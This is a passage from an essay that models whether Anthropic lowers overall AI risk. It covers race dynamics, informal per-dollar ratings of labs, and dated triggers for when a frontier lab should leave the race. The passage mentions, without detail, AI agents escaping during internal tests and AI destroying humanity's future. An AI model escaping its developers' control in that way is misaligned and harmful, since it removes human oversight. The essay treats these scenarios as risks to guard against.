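The gap in risk between Plans A and D is 47 points, so a lab's political effects could matter more than its own restraint. If its presence lowered the chance of an international slowdown by three percentage points and a race took its place, the added risk would be 1.4 points, enough to cancel the net benefit. Raising the chance of a slowdown by three points would roughly double that benefit. Critics say Anthropic makes a dangerous race look responsible, while supporters credit it with making a slowdown respectable. They are therefore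 arguing about what may be the largest term in the estimate.

A cruder attempt came from an online discussion in which someone asked people to rate AI labs by their effect on the future per dollar spent. One commentator guessed that if an average lab scores −100, Anthropic scores −75. The commentator thought that Anthropic made things worse by adding competition, but that a superintelligence under its control would be slightly less likely to kill everyone. The commentator also saw a substantial chance, though below 50 per cent, that Anthropic was the worst lab, because its reputation for safety might prevent good regulation. Another participant also gave every lab a negative score but was unsure of the size by orders of magnitude.

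These scores rest on general impressions, without a model or data. Even if they are right, they don't show whether the world is better off with Anthropic. If every dollar Anthropic spends would otherwise have gone to an average lab, its existence improves the score by 25 per dollar. If only half would have, the world without Anthropic scores −50 per dollar, which is better than the −75 with it. The break-even share is 75 per cent.

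Carlsmith's verdict on Anthropic is cautiously favourable, but he doesn't express it as a score. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks Anthropic could play a serious part in that. His example shows that someone can believe a company is dangerous and still expect it to lower the total risk. It is also possible for the most careful company in the industry to raise the total risk.

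### When to hold and when to quit

A lab should ignore sunk costs, but doing so can mislead it if it keeps pushing back its predicted date for the critical moment. In the worked example, holding for three years loses 0.09 points overall. When only one year remains, the same benefit of 0.21 exceeds the remaining cost of 0.10, so staying looks worthwhile. If the critical moment doesn't arrive and the lab again expects it in a year, staying looks just as good, and the lab can keep waiting like the owner of Pollock's wine.

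Predictions with dates make this harder. With the other factors unchanged from the example, staying at the frontier for another year makes sense if the critical moment has at least a 24 per cent chance of coming within that year. If a lab predicted that the moment would come in 2027 and it didn't, the lab should explain why the chance for 2028 is still that high. It should also have written down beforehand what would change its mind. Someone who expects the chance to be low next year but much higher later can still justify staying, but should also give that later date in advance.

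Each of the other factors can have its own test. At the end of 2026, directors, employees or donors could write down predictions like those below.

| Factor | Dated prediction |
|---|---|
| A critical moment comes | By the end of 2027, a frontier lab reports that AI carries out most of its research without human direction |
| The lab is at the frontier | In every quarter of 2027, its best model is within three months of the leader's |
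| It recognises the moment | In 2027, it halts any internal test within a day of the first sign that agents have escaped |
| It acts | It observes its 14-day waiting period for every model in 2027 that advances the frontier |
| Its action succeeds | By July 2027, at least one rival adopts a waiting period of its own |

Some of these would be only weak evidence, since a lab that can keep a two-week rule may still be unable to give up first place. But people would have the answers before the critical moment, while they can still use them.

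The option to quit has value only if the lab would quit after bad results. Assume that one year of such tests would reveal whether the lab's chance of acting is really 0.8 or 0.2, with equal odds at the outset. A lab that holds for three years whatever the result loses 0.09 points, while one that holds for a year and quits if the answer is 0.2 loses only 0.03. If the holding cost were 0.08 points a year instead of 0.1, the first lab would lose 0.03 and the second would gain slightly.

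Triggers have to define in advance what counts as a chance to act. Otherwise the lab can claim afterwards that every missed chance came at the wrong moment. Carlsmith thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and wishes he were more confident that it would. A reader of his post asked what conditions would make that the right choice. Employees who can answer this for themselves in advance will more easily notice if those conditions arrive.

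When a lab misses a chance to act, the estimate should fall by an amount that follows from earlier beliefs. In the earlier example with two types of lab, a lab at the frontier has a 75 per cent chance of being the driven type and a 35 per cent chance of acting on a clear trigger. If a clear trigger comes and the lab carries on, the chance that it is the restrained type falls from 25 to 8 per cent, and the chance that it will act next time falls to 25 per cent. If it does act, the chance that it will act next time rises to 54 per cent.

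Actions that require little sacrifice should move the estimate much less. If a restrained lab would delay a training run by six weeks 95 per cent of the time and a driven lab 70 per cent of the time, seeing the delay raises the estimated chance that the lab would act at a critical moment only from 35 to 39 per cent. Anthropic's November delay, which probably set capabilities back by a few days, is closer to this case than to a real test of its willingness to lose the lead.

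If the other factors stay the same, one missed chance leaves the expected benefit at 0.10 points, barely enough to justify one more year at the frontier. After a second missed chance, the probability of acting is about 21 per cent and the expected benefit is 0.09 points, so the lab should give up its place even if it is sure that the critical period will end within a year. It could do so without closing, either by becoming a close follower or, as Carlsmith suggests, by working only on advocacy and alignment research that it publishes.
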